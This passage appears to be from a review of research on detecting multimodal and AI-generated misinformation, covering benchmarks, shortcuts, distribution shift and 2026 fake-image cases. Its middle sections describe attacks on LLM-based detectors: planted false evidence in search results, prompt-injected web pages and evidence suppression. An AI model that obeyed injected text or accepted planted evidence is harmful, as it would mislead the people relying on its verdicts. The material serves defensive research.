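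The ranking depends on whether a true caption with a regenerated picture counts as true or false. Counting all such pairs as false would raise GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the regenerated pairs from 64.4% to 78.7% and lower LEMMA's from 68.9% to 35.8%. DriftBench gives good evidence that a new picture changes verdicts, but how many of the changed verdicts are mistakes depends on whether a platform accepts synthetic illustrations, and perhaps on whether the publisher labels them.

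The tested models are also old. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, so the scores do not indicate how the best models of late 2026 would do.

### Adding a test for synthetic images

When a search finds no earlier copy of a picture, a natural next step is to use an image detector to check whether it is synthetic or edited. *Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the detector's result helps a system that also looks for evidence.

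Their system investigates the text and the picture separately. At each step, a language model chooses a tool, such as a web search or an image analysis, and adds the result to its evidence. The program explores several possible sequences of steps and gives each one a value

V = λ · S_T + (1 − λ) · S_C

where S_T measures how varied and coherent the search has been, S_C how strongly the evidence supports a conclusion, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. The search ends early once S_T · S_C passes a threshold, so a confident conclusion from a poor search is not enough. Two language models then debate the evidence, one as a sceptic and one as a supporter, and a third gives the verdict.

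A second version added the image detector's verdict and confidence to the evidence before the search began. The table shows F1 scores on two collections. MMFakeBench consists mostly of false text and misused pictures, while DGM4 contains edited faces and altered captions.

| System | MMFakeBench | DGM4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of five image detectors, alone | 53% | 49% |
| Evidence search with an image detector | 74% | 51% |
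| Evidence search only | 81% | 55% |

The image detectors were bound to do poorly alone, since the test was whether the whole claim was true. Adding a detector to the evidence search made the search worse, which is the more useful result. When a real photograph is paired out of context with a false story, the detector can correctly call the photograph real and still lend support to the story.

A detector's mistakes can also end an investigation early. In one case, a face swap was so clean that the detector classified the picture as real with high confidence. The system then stopped examining the picture, found sources that supported the accompanying text, and accepted the pair.

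Information about origin can still help, as it did on Weibo26 for a detector whose training data included generated items that were true. Sagar and colleagues instead gave a ready-made verdict on origin to a system without such training. They do not identify the image detector in their results table, and the five candidates are older designs. A better detector, or one used only after the search, might do less harm.

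The 55% score on DGM4 also shows a limit of outside evidence. Many edits in DGM4 are small, such as a different face or expression in an otherwise accurate report. A system can confirm the report from web pages and still miss the edit, unless it finds the original photograph and compares it with the edited one.

### Checking what a picture asserts

In *EviScene*, Wang and colleagues gave models the tools to make such comparisons. The task was the same as in their test without search, but a model could now take up to 24 actions, including searching the web, running a reverse image search on all or part of the picture, reading pages, and comparing the picture with others. They blocked fact-checking sites so that the models could not copy a published verdict.

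The table shows balanced accuracy before and after the models received these tools. The last column shows how often a model with tools both gave the right verdict and cited enough evidence for the deciding fact.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, no tools | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Right verdict with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 42.9% |
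| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 42.9% |

Search improved accuracy for four of the five models, but only by 2 to 7 points. About a third of GPT-5.5's correct verdicts lacked enough evidence. Evidence can fall short even when it concerns the right subject. In one example, an image showed the opening of a museum, while the records concerned its construction, and a system had to notice the difference.

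Search also made some models too suspicious. The small Qwen model accepted 79.1% of the supported images without tools, but only 51.2% with them. Perhaps it treated a failure to find support as a sign that the image was false, which would be a serious fault when checking local news. Its gain in accuracy came from images the researchers constructed. On images collected from the web, its balanced accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.3%.

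Training corrected much of this. Wang and colleagues trained the small model on 4,872 investigations by the larger Qwen model, then on corrected decisions from its own searches. After training, it accepted 80.1% of the supported images and rejected 78.0% of the unsupported ones, and it cited enough evidence for a correct verdict in 52.3% of all cases. However, Gemini 3.7 Flash judged whether the evidence was sufficient, and it had also helped select and review the corrections used in training, so the small model may have learned partly to produce answers that Gemini tends to accept.

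The researchers then removed groups of tools from the trained model:

| Tools removed | Balanced accuracy | Right verdict with enough evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 52.3% |
| Web search | 74.4% | 35.9% |
| Image searches | 74.5% | 40.0% |
| Page reading and picture comparison | 76.6% | 46.0% |

Image search mattered about as much for accuracy as web search, even though many of the test images were generated. A search can still find reference pictures of the person or place even when it finds no copy of the generated image. Comparing the Port Ellery picture with such a reference could reveal the extra pier, but a picture with the correct number of piers would not show that the bridge had collapsed.

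### What it costs to check a generated story

A thorough investigation costs more than a single request to a model. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared the cost of writing misleading articles with the cost of checking them, but it covers only text. The researchers used seven language models and seven published methods for getting models to write misinformation, on 60 topics from health to finance. For each combination of model, method and topic, they requested one invented article and one misleading rewrite of a true article. These 5,880 requests included some that led to refusals or failed outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then checked the usable articles with web search.

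| Model that wrote the article | Cost to write | Cost to check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 cents | 15.48 cents | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 cents | 16.87 cents | 13.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 cents | 21.60 cents | 169.0 |
| All seven models | 1.45 cents | 17.86 cents | 12.4 |

The ratio between checking and writing costs varies mainly because some models write much more cheaply than others. Checking an article always cost between 15 and 22 cents, about two thirds of it for searches, by the researchers' estimate. At the average prices, 1,000 articles would cost $14.50 to write and $178.60 to check.

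A simpler check can cost far less, as Ullrich's figure of 1.3 cents shows. That system checked short claims against a prepared text collection, so the two prices are not directly comparable. A platform can also reuse one verdict for many copies of a story, but this saves less if the forger rewrites every copy.

The invented articles often combined real institutions with invented people. Depending on the model, 52% to about 90% of the institutions were real, but only 5% to 36% of the people were. A checker who looks up the Port Ellery council will find it, but may take longer to establish that the quoted engineer does not exist.

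Rewritten articles can be harder to catch because most of their claims may be true. With one method, the checker found support for 82.7% of the claims in the rewrites, compared with about 96% in the original articles. If an article makes ten claims and only one is false, checking three at random gives a 30% chance of finding it. Checking all ten takes more work, and public sources may not be enough to refute the false one.

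Huang and colleagues also had a language model rate how hard each article looked to verify. The checker more often lacked enough evidence for a verdict on articles rated as harder. The researchers assumed throughout that nobody had manipulated the search results.

### Planted evidence

DriftBench does not make that assumption. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o write false evidence for or against a story and added it to the five items the search had found. The table shows the effect on pairs with regenerated pictures.

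| Detector | Accuracy | True pairs accepted | False pairs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.4% → 44.6% | 35.7% → 3.3% | 93.1% → 86.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.4% → 66.7% | 53.5% → 45.4% | 91.4% → 87.9% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 63.7% → 37.2% | 62.7% → 23.2% | 64.7% → 51.2% |
| CMIE | 72.4% → 66.8% | 72.8% → 66.2% | 72.1% → 67.3% |
| SNIFFER | 73.5% → 70.3% | 76.0% → 73.4% | 71.1% → 67.1% |
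| LEMMA | 68.9% → 41.9% | 83.1% → 43.2% | 54.7% → 40.7% |

Accuracy fell by 3 to 27 percentage points, leaving three detectors below the 50% expected from guessing. Five of the six lost more accuracy on true stories than on false ones, so in this test planted evidence was better at discrediting true stories than at getting false ones accepted.

Outside evidence could still mislead the detector. One false pair combined a caption about the racehorse trainer Nicky Henderson and the horse Bobs Worth with a regenerated picture of a horse from another story. Claude rejected the pair when the search had found only pages about horse breeding. After the researchers added a title that paraphrased the caption, Claude cited the title as direct confirmation and accepted the pair.

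LEMMA lost 27.0 points, more than any other detector, although the published discussion says it stayed relatively stable because it filters its evidence. That claim may come from an error in the preprint, where the main table on planted evidence repeated the results for regenerated pictures, in which LEMMA lost only 10.7 points. The conference version has the right numbers but kept the sentence about LEMMA's stability. The related claim that general-purpose models are more vulnerable than specialised ones is also doubtful, since Claude lost about as few points as CMIE.

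The test probably overstates how often such an attack would work, because the researchers put the false evidence directly into the detector's list. A real forger would first have to get a document into the search results. If planted documents reached the list in 30% of searches, LEMMA's detection of false pairs would fall by about 4 points instead of 14. That percentage could be much higher for searches about a small town like Port Ellery, where planted documents would have few genuine pages to outrank.

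DriftBench planted only text, but a forger could also plant pictures, such as several generated views of the same broken bridge. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) offers a way to separate the effects of false text from those of misleading images in systems that answer questions from retrieved text and images. It tests each question under 16 conditions, which pair clean or false text with a clean image or one of seven kinds of misleading image.

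### Attacks on detectors that investigate in steps

Systems that plan their own searches give an attacker more places to interfere. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*, a July 2026 survey by Wei, Hu and colleagues, describes several. An attacker can word a claim so that the system splits it into unhelpful questions, or write false documents that answer the questions the system is likely to search for. A web page can contain text that the model treats as instructions. Where several models work together, one that accepts a false finding can pass it to the rest. The swapped face that the image detector classified as real shows how one early error can affect every later step, even when nobody has attacked the system itself.

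An attacker can mislead a detector without getting it to accept a false document. According to the survey, some attacks fill the search results with pages that crowd out useful evidence. A detector that treats missing support as a sign of falsehood, as the small Qwen model may have done, could then reject a true story.

Wei and colleagues also review defences. A system can rate the reliability of each source, trace a wrong answer back to the documents that caused it, or assess documents separately before combining the results. In the simplest form of separate assessment, each document gets one vote. With five documents, a forger would need to plant three to control the outcome, provided the system counts copies of the same text only once.

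Voting works poorly when there is little genuine evidence. If the local newspaper has the only page saying that the Port Ellery bridge is open, two planted reports of a collapse can outvote it. Giving the newspaper more weight would help, but the system would need to verify that the newspaper is reliable and that the page really belongs to it. Wei and colleagues found no defences in the misinformation literature aimed directly at attacks that suppress useful evidence or work across many topics.

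## How much accuracy survives a new generator, publisher, topic or year?

Even without an attack, a detector can lose accuracy when the news differs from what it was trained on. Sharma and Patil (2026), in *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?*, found that detectors of image-text pairs averaged 88% accuracy on one dataset when trained on it and 51% when trained on a different one. Smaller changes can reduce accuracy much less. In tests on text, new publishers and new political leanings affected accuracy, but a new event did not.

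Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2024), in *Yesterday's News*, distinguish six kinds of distribution shift, and generated news adds a seventh:

| What changes | Example for a detector trained on news about Port Ellery |
|---|---|
| Time | The same newspaper three years later |
| Event | A flood, when no training story mentioned one |
| Topic | Football instead of council politics |
| Publisher | The next town's newspaper |
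| Political leaning | Left-wing sites, after training on centrist and right-wing ones |
| Type of misinformation | Miracle cures instead of imitation news reports |
| Generator | Stories and pictures from a newly released model |

Several of these usually change at once, which makes it hard to tell why a score has fallen.

### How a shortcut inflates a score

Suppose a developer collects true stories from the Port Ellery newspaper and an equal number of false ones from other sources. The newspaper opens 98% of its stories with a dateline (the name of the town in capitals), while 2% of the false stories have one. Judging a story by its content, such as whether it names sources that a reader could check, gives the right verdict 80% of the time.

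A detector that learns both clues, and treats them as independent, gives each a weight equal to the logarithm of its odds:

dateline: ln(0.98 / 0.02) = 3.9

content: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.4

The dateline always outweighs the content, so the detector's verdict in effect depends only on the dateline. On new stories from the same sources, it is right 98% of the time.

The next town's newspaper does not use datelines. Even when the content of a true story correctly suggests that it is true, the log-odds that it is false are 3.9 (from the missing dateline) − 1.4 (from the content) = 2.5, a probability of 92%. The detector flags every story without a dateline, so its accuracy on an even mix of true and false stories is 50%. It would have scored 80% if it had learned only from the content.

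The developer can't discover this by setting aside a random fifth of the stories as a test, because the shortcut works there too. The test has to contain something the training data lacked.

### Why detectors score 99.7% on Twitter posts

Chen, Li and colleagues report one of the highest published scores in their 2026 AAAI conference paper, *Toward Multimodal Fake News Detection by Multi-perspective Rationale Generation and Verification*. In their system, MMRGV, a vision-language model comments on the text, the picture and how well they match, and a smaller network learns which comments to rely on. Its accuracy was 99.72% on a widely used set of Twitter posts, 96.6% on an older Weibo dataset and 87.7% on GossipCop.

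The Twitter posts contain few different pictures. *Multimodal Matching-aware Co-attention Networks with Mutual Knowledge Distillation for Fake News Detection* (2022) counts 514 for 13,924 posts, or about 27 posts per picture. Chen and colleagues divided the posts into training, validation and test portions in the ratio 6:2:2, with the same share of false posts in each, but they do not mention keeping posts about the same event together. If a picture appears in m posts and each post has a 60% chance of going into the training portion, the chance that a test post's picture also appears in the training data is

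1 − 0.4^(m−1)

This figure is 84% for a picture with three posts and over 99.9% for one with ten. If posts that share a picture usually have the same label, a detector can score very well by memorizing pictures.

Detectors can also use topic as a shortcut. According to *Is Multi-Modal Necessarily Better?*, words such as "syrian" and "hero" stand out in the false posts, and "earthquake" and "hurricane" in the true ones.

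General-purpose models that had not trained on the dataset could not exploit these patterns, and they did much worse. Qwen2-VL reached 74.0% on Twitter and 87.1% on Weibo, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.8% and 83.8%. MMRGV led Qwen2-VL by 26 points on Twitter but only 10 on Weibo. Training on a task normally helps, but the unusually large lead on Twitter would be expected if models could score well there by memorizing the training data. Chen and colleagues say that the Twitter dataset appears saturated. Another detector in their comparison scored 99.79%, and MMRGV scored 99.93% even after they removed one of its parts.

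Other researchers have avoided the problem for years. *Exploiting Multi-domain Visual Information for Fake News Detection* (2019) grouped Weibo posts into 200 clusters and kept each event within one portion of the data. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (2021) and *Enhancing Fake News Detection in Social Media via Label Propagation* (2024) also separated events in the Twitter data, while *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (2022) excluded that data because of its duplicates. The more recent Weibo26 dataset, from *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era*, also keeps each event within one portion, and the best detector tested on it reached 91.0%.

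That score comes from different posts and a different detector, so it does not measure how much the random split raised MMRGV's results. A direct test would be to train MMRGV twice on the Twitter posts, once split at random and once split by event.

### New publishers, topics and years

Verhoeven and colleagues made this kind of comparison on text. Their dataset, misinfo-general, contains 4.2 million articles from 488 publishers, published between 2017 and 2022. They took the labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site where volunteers rate publishers, and counted every article from a questionable, conspiracy, pseudoscience or satire publisher as unreliable. To make shortcuts harder to learn, they removed duplicates and masked publishers' references to themselves.

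They trained the same kind of detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, on several different splits. Each split held back one kind of article for the test. They measured the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of unreliable and reliable articles classified correctly, FP is the number of reliable articles flagged as unreliable, and FN is the number of unreliable articles missed. Guessing gives a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 0, and perfect classification gives 1. A detector that catches 140 of 200 unreliable articles and wrongly flags 40 of 800 reliable ones has an MCC of 0.68.

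| Articles held back for the test | MCC on familiar articles | MCC on held-back articles |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Other years, same publishers | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Covid-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Less common topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Smaller publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| Left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Conspiracy and pseudoscience sites | 0.43 | 0.42 |
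| Questionable sources | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Covid-19 brought many new words into the news but did not make the detector less accurate. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that established publishers wrote about the pandemic much as they had about earlier events. Questionable sources were harder to recognise than conspiracy sites, probably because questionable sources imitate reliable news, while conspiracy sites tend to cover different subjects.

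The figure for other years may overstate the effect of time. Detectors trained on data from 2020, 2021 or 2022 scored between 0.45 and 0.47 on one another's years, about as well as on their own. Scores were lowest on data from 2017, at 0.26 to 0.34 for detectors trained on later years. The dataset's mix of publishers also changed over the years, and the researchers think such differences in the mix explain more of the fall than changes in how publishers write.

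When the researchers trained the detector on only the most prolific publisher of each type, the performance gap between familiar and new publishers grew from about 0.1 to 0.5. The detector still had hundreds of thousands of articles to learn from, but it could now do well by recognising a handful of house styles. GossipCop carries the same risk because all its true stories come from E! Online.

Detectors are less accurate on articles from small publishers, even when the training data include those publishers. Each tenfold increase in a publisher's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct classification by 1.9. A detector trained on national news would therefore probably be less accurate on a newspaper the size of Port Ellery's than on national news.

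Because of the labels, these scores measure how well the detector recognises unreliable publishers more than how well it recognises false stories. Most articles from unreliable publishers break no obvious journalistic rule. The researchers read 157 articles chosen from across the types of publisher and judged only 30 to be probably or almost certainly not credible. Verhoeven and colleagues assume that a shift harms both tasks similarly, but they did not test this.

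General-purpose models do not clearly solve the problem. On a sample of 28,000 articles, DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.52 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.46, against 0.41 for the trained detectors. However, the general-purpose models' explanations often referred to publishers and people covered in their training data, so much of this news was not new to them.

### New language models

Detectors can cope better with a new language model than with a new newspaper. In *LLM Detectors Still Fall Short of Real World*, Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2024) trained detectors to distinguish CNN articles from machine-written versions. The detectors judged only the text's origin, not its truth. The researchers used three small models to write the training articles and three others for further tests, and set the detectors to flag at most about 5% of genuine CNN articles.

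One detector, trained on articles by three models, caught 95% of those by a fourth, Zephyr. But it wrongly flagged 40% of human-written BBC articles, compared with 6% of those from CNN. A version trained on only one model's articles wrongly flagged 32% of the BBC articles and 4% of the CNN ones. The researchers think the main difference between the outlets is British versus American English.

Fast-DetectGPT, which had not trained on CNN's articles, flagged 5% of the articles from both outlets, but it was easier to evade. When the researchers made Zephyr's word choice more varied, Fast-DetectGPT caught 54% of its articles, while the detector trained on the mixture caught 88%. Training had made that detector harder to evade but tied it to CNN's style. MiRAGe's text detector, trained on New York Times captions, was similarly tied to that newspaper's style.

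Developers can also update a detector whenever a new model appears, but training on the newest examples can damage what the detector learned from earlier ones, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. *Catching Chameleons* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposed DELD, a method to prevent this in text detectors.

DELD leaves the underlying language model unchanged. For each new generator k, it learns a short series of vectors, P_k, and places it in front of the news text X:

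X′ = [P_k; P_{k−1}; …; P_1; X]

The vectors from earlier generators stay fixed, so training on new examples cannot overwrite them. Only the new vectors and the final classifier change.

The researchers trained detectors on human-written disinformation, then on disinformation by Vicuna, Llama and ChatGPT in turn. The table shows the accuracy of BERT-based detectors on all four sources after the last update. For comparison, the last two rows show detectors trained on all the data at once.

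| Training | Human | Vicuna | Llama | ChatGPT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, ordinary | 69.6% | 66.3% | 74.7% | 83.1% | 73.4% |
| One after another, DELD | 82.7% | 81.9% | 78.9% | 97.3% | 85.2% |
| All at once, ordinary | 77.5% | 71.7% | 69.5% | 87.2% | 76.5% |
| All at once, DELD | 94.4% | 80.6% | 81.9% | 92.5% | 87.4% |

DELD raised the average by 11.8 points when the data arrived one set after another, and by 10.9 points when all the data arrived together and there was nothing to forget. Most of the improvement must therefore come from something other than protection against forgetting.

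The scores may also be unreliable. Without training, GPT-4 Turbo had a reported accuracy of 10.3% on the human-written set, which contains equal numbers of true and false items. Random guessing would get about 50%, so a result this low may indicate a fault in the scoring or the labels.

DELD also needs labelled examples from each new generator, and its test includes only generators that the detector has already trained on. The test shows how well a detector can adapt once it has those examples, but not how well it would do on the day a new model comes out. RADAR offers some evidence of that, since it kept its lead on stories by GPT-5.3 Instant, a model new to it.

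### New image generators

Detectors of AI-made pictures can lose much more accuracy. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors from 2026 on pictures by GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. They collected 726 real images and the same number from each generator. The images show natural scenes, documents or web pages, or a mix of pictures and text, as in news pages and social media posts. They generated pictures from written descriptions, recreated real pictures from captions, and edited parts of real ones.

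The table compares accuracy on two older collections, GenImage and UFD, with accuracy on the new pictures. It covers only a picture's origin, not whether the picture supports a true story.

| Detector | GenImage | UFD | GPT Image 2 | Nano Banana 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 91.6% | 96.9% | 82.5% | 80.7% |
| GAPL | 96.7% | 97.2% | 75.1% | 81.1% |
| IAPL | 96.7% | 95.6% | 70.4% | 72.3% |
| PGC | 98.3% | 90.6% | 57.2% | 72.8% |

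Besides the new generators, image processing and image content are possible causes. Zhang and colleagues shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, compressed it and blurred it slightly to imitate what happens when people share pictures online. The older collections contain mostly natural images, not documents.

Errors on real images show that changes other than a new generator matter, since no generator produced those images. PGC flagged 80.6% of the real natural scenes as generated. Its published results are inconsistent, but even the most favourable ones imply that it flagged nearly half of these images.

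News pages and social media posts are closest to multimodal fake news. Zhang and colleagues give accuracy and the share of generated images caught. Because the test had equal numbers of real and generated images, these two figures also determine the share of real images flagged:

real images flagged = 1 − (2 × accuracy − generated images caught)

The table shows both kinds of result for images that mix pictures and text. SAP-DSP is the researchers' own detector.

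| Detector | GPT Image 2 caught | Real images flagged | Nano Banana 2 caught | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 79.8% | 7.1% | 70.7% | 28.3% |
| PGC | 78.8% | 21.5% | 80.8% | 6.1% |
| LTD | 81.8% | 24.3% | 93.9% | 50.5% |
| IAPL | 89.9% | 57.6% | 63.6% | 68.7% |
| SAP-DSP | 92.9% | 8.1% | 97.0% | 11.1% |

These figures are rough because each test used only about 100 real and 100 generated images. Three of the four older detectors flagged more than a quarter of the real images as generated in at least one test, which would make them hard to use on genuine news pages. On documents and web pages, GAPL and IAPL missed more than half of the images made by GPT Image 2.

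SAP-DSP looks separately for odd textures and for structural faults, such as uneven lettering or broken lines in a table. It gives each kind of evidence a weight that depends on the image:

z = α_t · z_t + α_s · z_s, with α_t + α_s = 1

z_t is the texture vector and z_s is the structure vector. Without the structural part, accuracy on documents from GPT Image 2 fell from 87.9% to 82.7%.

Across the three types of image and both generators, SAP-DSP was 3 to 10 points more accurate than the best of the other four detectors. But it had been trained on half of the benchmark, including pictures from both generators. The older detectors probably had no such training, since their scores here are mostly close to their earlier ones. The gain shows that new training data helps, and possibly that the design does too, but not that SAP-DSP would recognise pictures from the next generator.

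### From one dataset to another

Sharma and Patil tested how image-text detectors perform when nearly everything about the data changes. They used 56,498 examples from three datasets: 11,000 from MMFakeBench, 14,159 from MiRAGeNews and 31,339 from VLDBench, which pairs news articles with images. They trained detectors on 80% of each dataset and tested them on the remaining 20% or on another dataset's test portion.

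Their detectors combined one of five image encoders (VGG-16, ResNet-50, ViT, CLIP or SigLIP) with one of five text encoders (BERT, DistilBERT, SBERT or the text half of CLIP or SigLIP). The encoders stayed fixed, and only a simple classifier on top of them was trained on the news. This classifier was either logistic regression or one of two methods that combine many decision trees, random forest and XGBoost.

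The researchers joined text and image in three ways. *Early fusion* trains one classifier on the two vectors placed side by side. *Mid fusion* trains separate classifiers for text and image and combines their scores, while *late fusion* combines their probabilities. All the combinations gave 225 detectors per dataset.

The table shows average accuracy for each pair of datasets, with ROC-AUC in brackets, both in percent.

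| Trained on | Tested on MMFakeBench | Tested on MiRAGeNews | Tested on VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 76.6 (82.9) | 57.8 (67.7) | 57.4 (56.6) |
| MiRAGeNews | 55.4 (69.3) | 88.3 (94.6) | 44.9 (48.9) |
| VLDBench | 48.7 (54.7) | 51.4 (53.1) | 63.9 (68.4) |

Detectors trained on MiRAGeNews did no better than guessing on VLDBench. On MMFakeBench, their accuracy was only 55.4%, but they still ranked false items above true ones fairly often (ROC-AUC 69.3), so part of the problem was the threshold for calling an item false. A developer with some labelled examples from the new source could recover some accuracy by adjusting that threshold. This would not help on VLDBench, because the detectors' rankings there were not useful.

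Part of the fall comes from a change in the task. A detector can do well on MiRAGeNews by recognising Midjourney's pictures, but that helps little with a false article that has a genuine photograph. When Sharma and Patil withheld the picture from detectors trained on MiRAGeNews, accuracy fell by 26.6 points, compared with 8.5 points when they withheld the text. On VLDBench, the falls were 14.2 and 3.5 points. The detectors also read at most 64 tokens of text, which is enough for a caption but covers only the opening of an article. This limit may have made VLDBench harder.

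A detector's design mattered much less than its training data. The next table shows ROC-AUC on each dataset for detectors trained on that dataset and, after the arrow, for those trained on the other two.

| Design | MMFakeBench | MiRAGeNews | VLDBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 83.7 → 62.3 | 95.1 → 61.0 | 69.9 → 53.1 |
| Mid fusion | 82.8 → 61.9 | 94.5 → 60.2 | 67.6 → 52.6 |
| Late fusion | 82.3 → 61.7 | 94.3 → 60.0 | 67.5 → 52.6 |
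| Logistic regression | 83.6 → 63.1 | 96.8 → 62.0 | 69.6 → 52.8 |
| XGBoost | 85.5 → 62.6 | 96.2 → 61.9 | 70.6 → 52.8 |
| Random forest | 79.8 → 60.2 | 90.9 → 57.2 | 64.9 → 52.6 |

Early fusion was the best way to combine text and image on average, but it never led by more than about two and a half points. The choice of image encoder mattered most on familiar data, where SigLIP led CLIP by 1.8 points in precision, averaged over true and false verdicts. On unfamiliar datasets, the lead shrank to 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. A developer who compares designs on a single dataset could therefore pick one that has no advantage on others.

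Because the encoders stayed fixed, the study leaves open whether detectors that train the whole network, or large vision-language models, would transfer better.

### News from after a model's training

General-purpose models do not need to train on a particular fake news dataset, but their knowledge stops at a certain date. Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026) built the *VeriTaS* benchmark to measure the effect of this cutoff. It has 25,000 claims that professional fact-checkers examined, 1,000 from each quarter between early 2020 and early 2026, in 54 languages. Many come with images or videos. The researchers plan to add new claims every quarter until at least the end of 2028.

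Each claim has a score s from −1 to 1. A low score means that it is false, misleading or attached to the wrong picture, and a high score means that it is acceptable as it stands. Models predict the score, and the researchers measure the mean squared error:

MSE = (1/N) Σ (ŝ_i − s_i)²

where ŝ_i is the prediction for claim i. Answering 0, for "not enough information", every time gives an error of about 1. A confident verdict in the wrong direction adds 4 to the sum.

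Without web search, every model's error was higher for claims from after its knowledge cutoff. The average rose from about 0.6 to over 0.8, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from about 0.3 to over 0.7. The models have different cutoff dates, so claims becoming harder over time is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The growing number of videos doesn't explain it either, because errors on text-only claims also rose.

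The next table shows results on claims from the first quarter of 2026, which are too recent to be in any of the models' training data. Accuracy here means correctly classifying claims as acceptable, unacceptable or uncertain. When the models searched the web, the researchers excluded anything published after the claim.

| Model | Error without search | Error with search | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search |
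|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.45 | 0.18 | 62.2% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.63 | 0.28 | 81.4% | 90.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 69.8% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 42.0% | 77.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.64 | 0.39 | 81.1% | 82.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.84 | 45.3% | 59.6% |

Search more than halved the error of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.5, but did not reduce GPT-4o's. Current evidence can therefore make up for much of what a model does not know, if the model can use it. With search, Claude's error was equivalent to reversing one verdict in 22 and getting the rest exactly right. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better.

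VeriTaS may also contain a shortcut. Fact-checkers rarely publish reviews of claims that turn out to be acceptable, so Rothermel and colleagues had language models correct false claims to produce most of the acceptable ones. They warn that a detector trained on the benchmark might learn to recognise the corrected claims by their style. The models they tested did not seem to benefit from this shortcut. GPT-5.2 accepted 66.3% of the corrected claims and 71.4% of acceptable claims in their original wording.

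Without search, several models were much worse at judging acceptable claims than unacceptable ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an error of 1.21 on acceptable claims and 0.05 on unacceptable ones. With search, its errors were 0.64 and 0.13. A model that rejects unfamiliar claims this readily could flag a genuine notice that a bridge had closed that morning, and a test on older news might not reveal the problem.

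## Is generated news evading detection outside the laboratory?

Generated news circulates widely and has fooled people in some cases, but there is little public evidence that forgers deliberately get it past automatic detectors. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a generated picture gets three million views, it has circulated, but the view count doesn't show how many people believed it or whether a detector examined it.

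| Claim | Public evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generated news circulates | Strong | Fact-checkers, researchers and AI companies have documented many cases |
| It misleads people | Moderate for individual cases, weak for the overall effect | Some readers and editors took generated items for genuine ones, but few studies measure belief |
| It gets past automatic detectors | Weak | In the best-documented cases with pictures, fact-checkers' tools recognised them as AI-made |

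### Three picture cases from late 2026

A Facebook page called Aussie News Today poses as an Australian news site, but its operators are in Sri Lanka. Summers examined several of its posts for the news agency AAP in *Australian news sensationalised with clickbait AI images* (October 2026) and found AI-generated pictures illustrating real events. When a car hit a crowd of rugby league fans in Newcastle, New South Wales, the page's picture looked nothing like real photographs of the crash. Google's detection tool found an invisible watermark in it, and the lettering on the emergency workers' uniforms was garbled. For a stabbing at a Sydney cinema, the page showed a building on a street corner, but Google Maps shows that the real cinema is not on a corner and has a different logo.

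A detector that judged only the text of these posts would have correctly accepted them. The posts resemble the DriftBench pairs in which a true caption accompanies a synthetic picture, but the page presented its pictures as photographs of the scene.

On 17 October 2026, during riots in Paris, a journalist on the television channel BFMTV said he had read police information about an attack on a couple aged 80. He said the attackers had robbed them and left them almost naked in the Place de la République. Nobody had confirmed the story, and Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) notes that the broadcast did not show the couple. The same day, an account on X posted a picture of an elderly couple in their underwear. The account's operators later confirmed to the BBC that the picture was AI-generated.

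Summers, in *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*, cites a France 24 investigation which reported that the original post had an AI flag. Other users then shared the picture without mentioning AI. One such post had passed 3 million views by 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). The picture lost its label through ordinary resharing, without anyone having to fool a detector.

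Fact-checkers exposed the image mainly through origin detection. Google's and OpenAI's tools both identified it as made with OpenAI software, and Theodosiou (2026), in *Image of elderly couple robbed during Paris protests is AI-generated*, also relied on AI detection tools. The image had visible errors too. Two figures shared one pair of legs, and France 24 noticed that a bollard did not match the usual Paris design.

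None of this could show whether the attack had happened, so journalists asked the Paris prosecutor's office, which had received no reports of it. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) also found no official confirmation.

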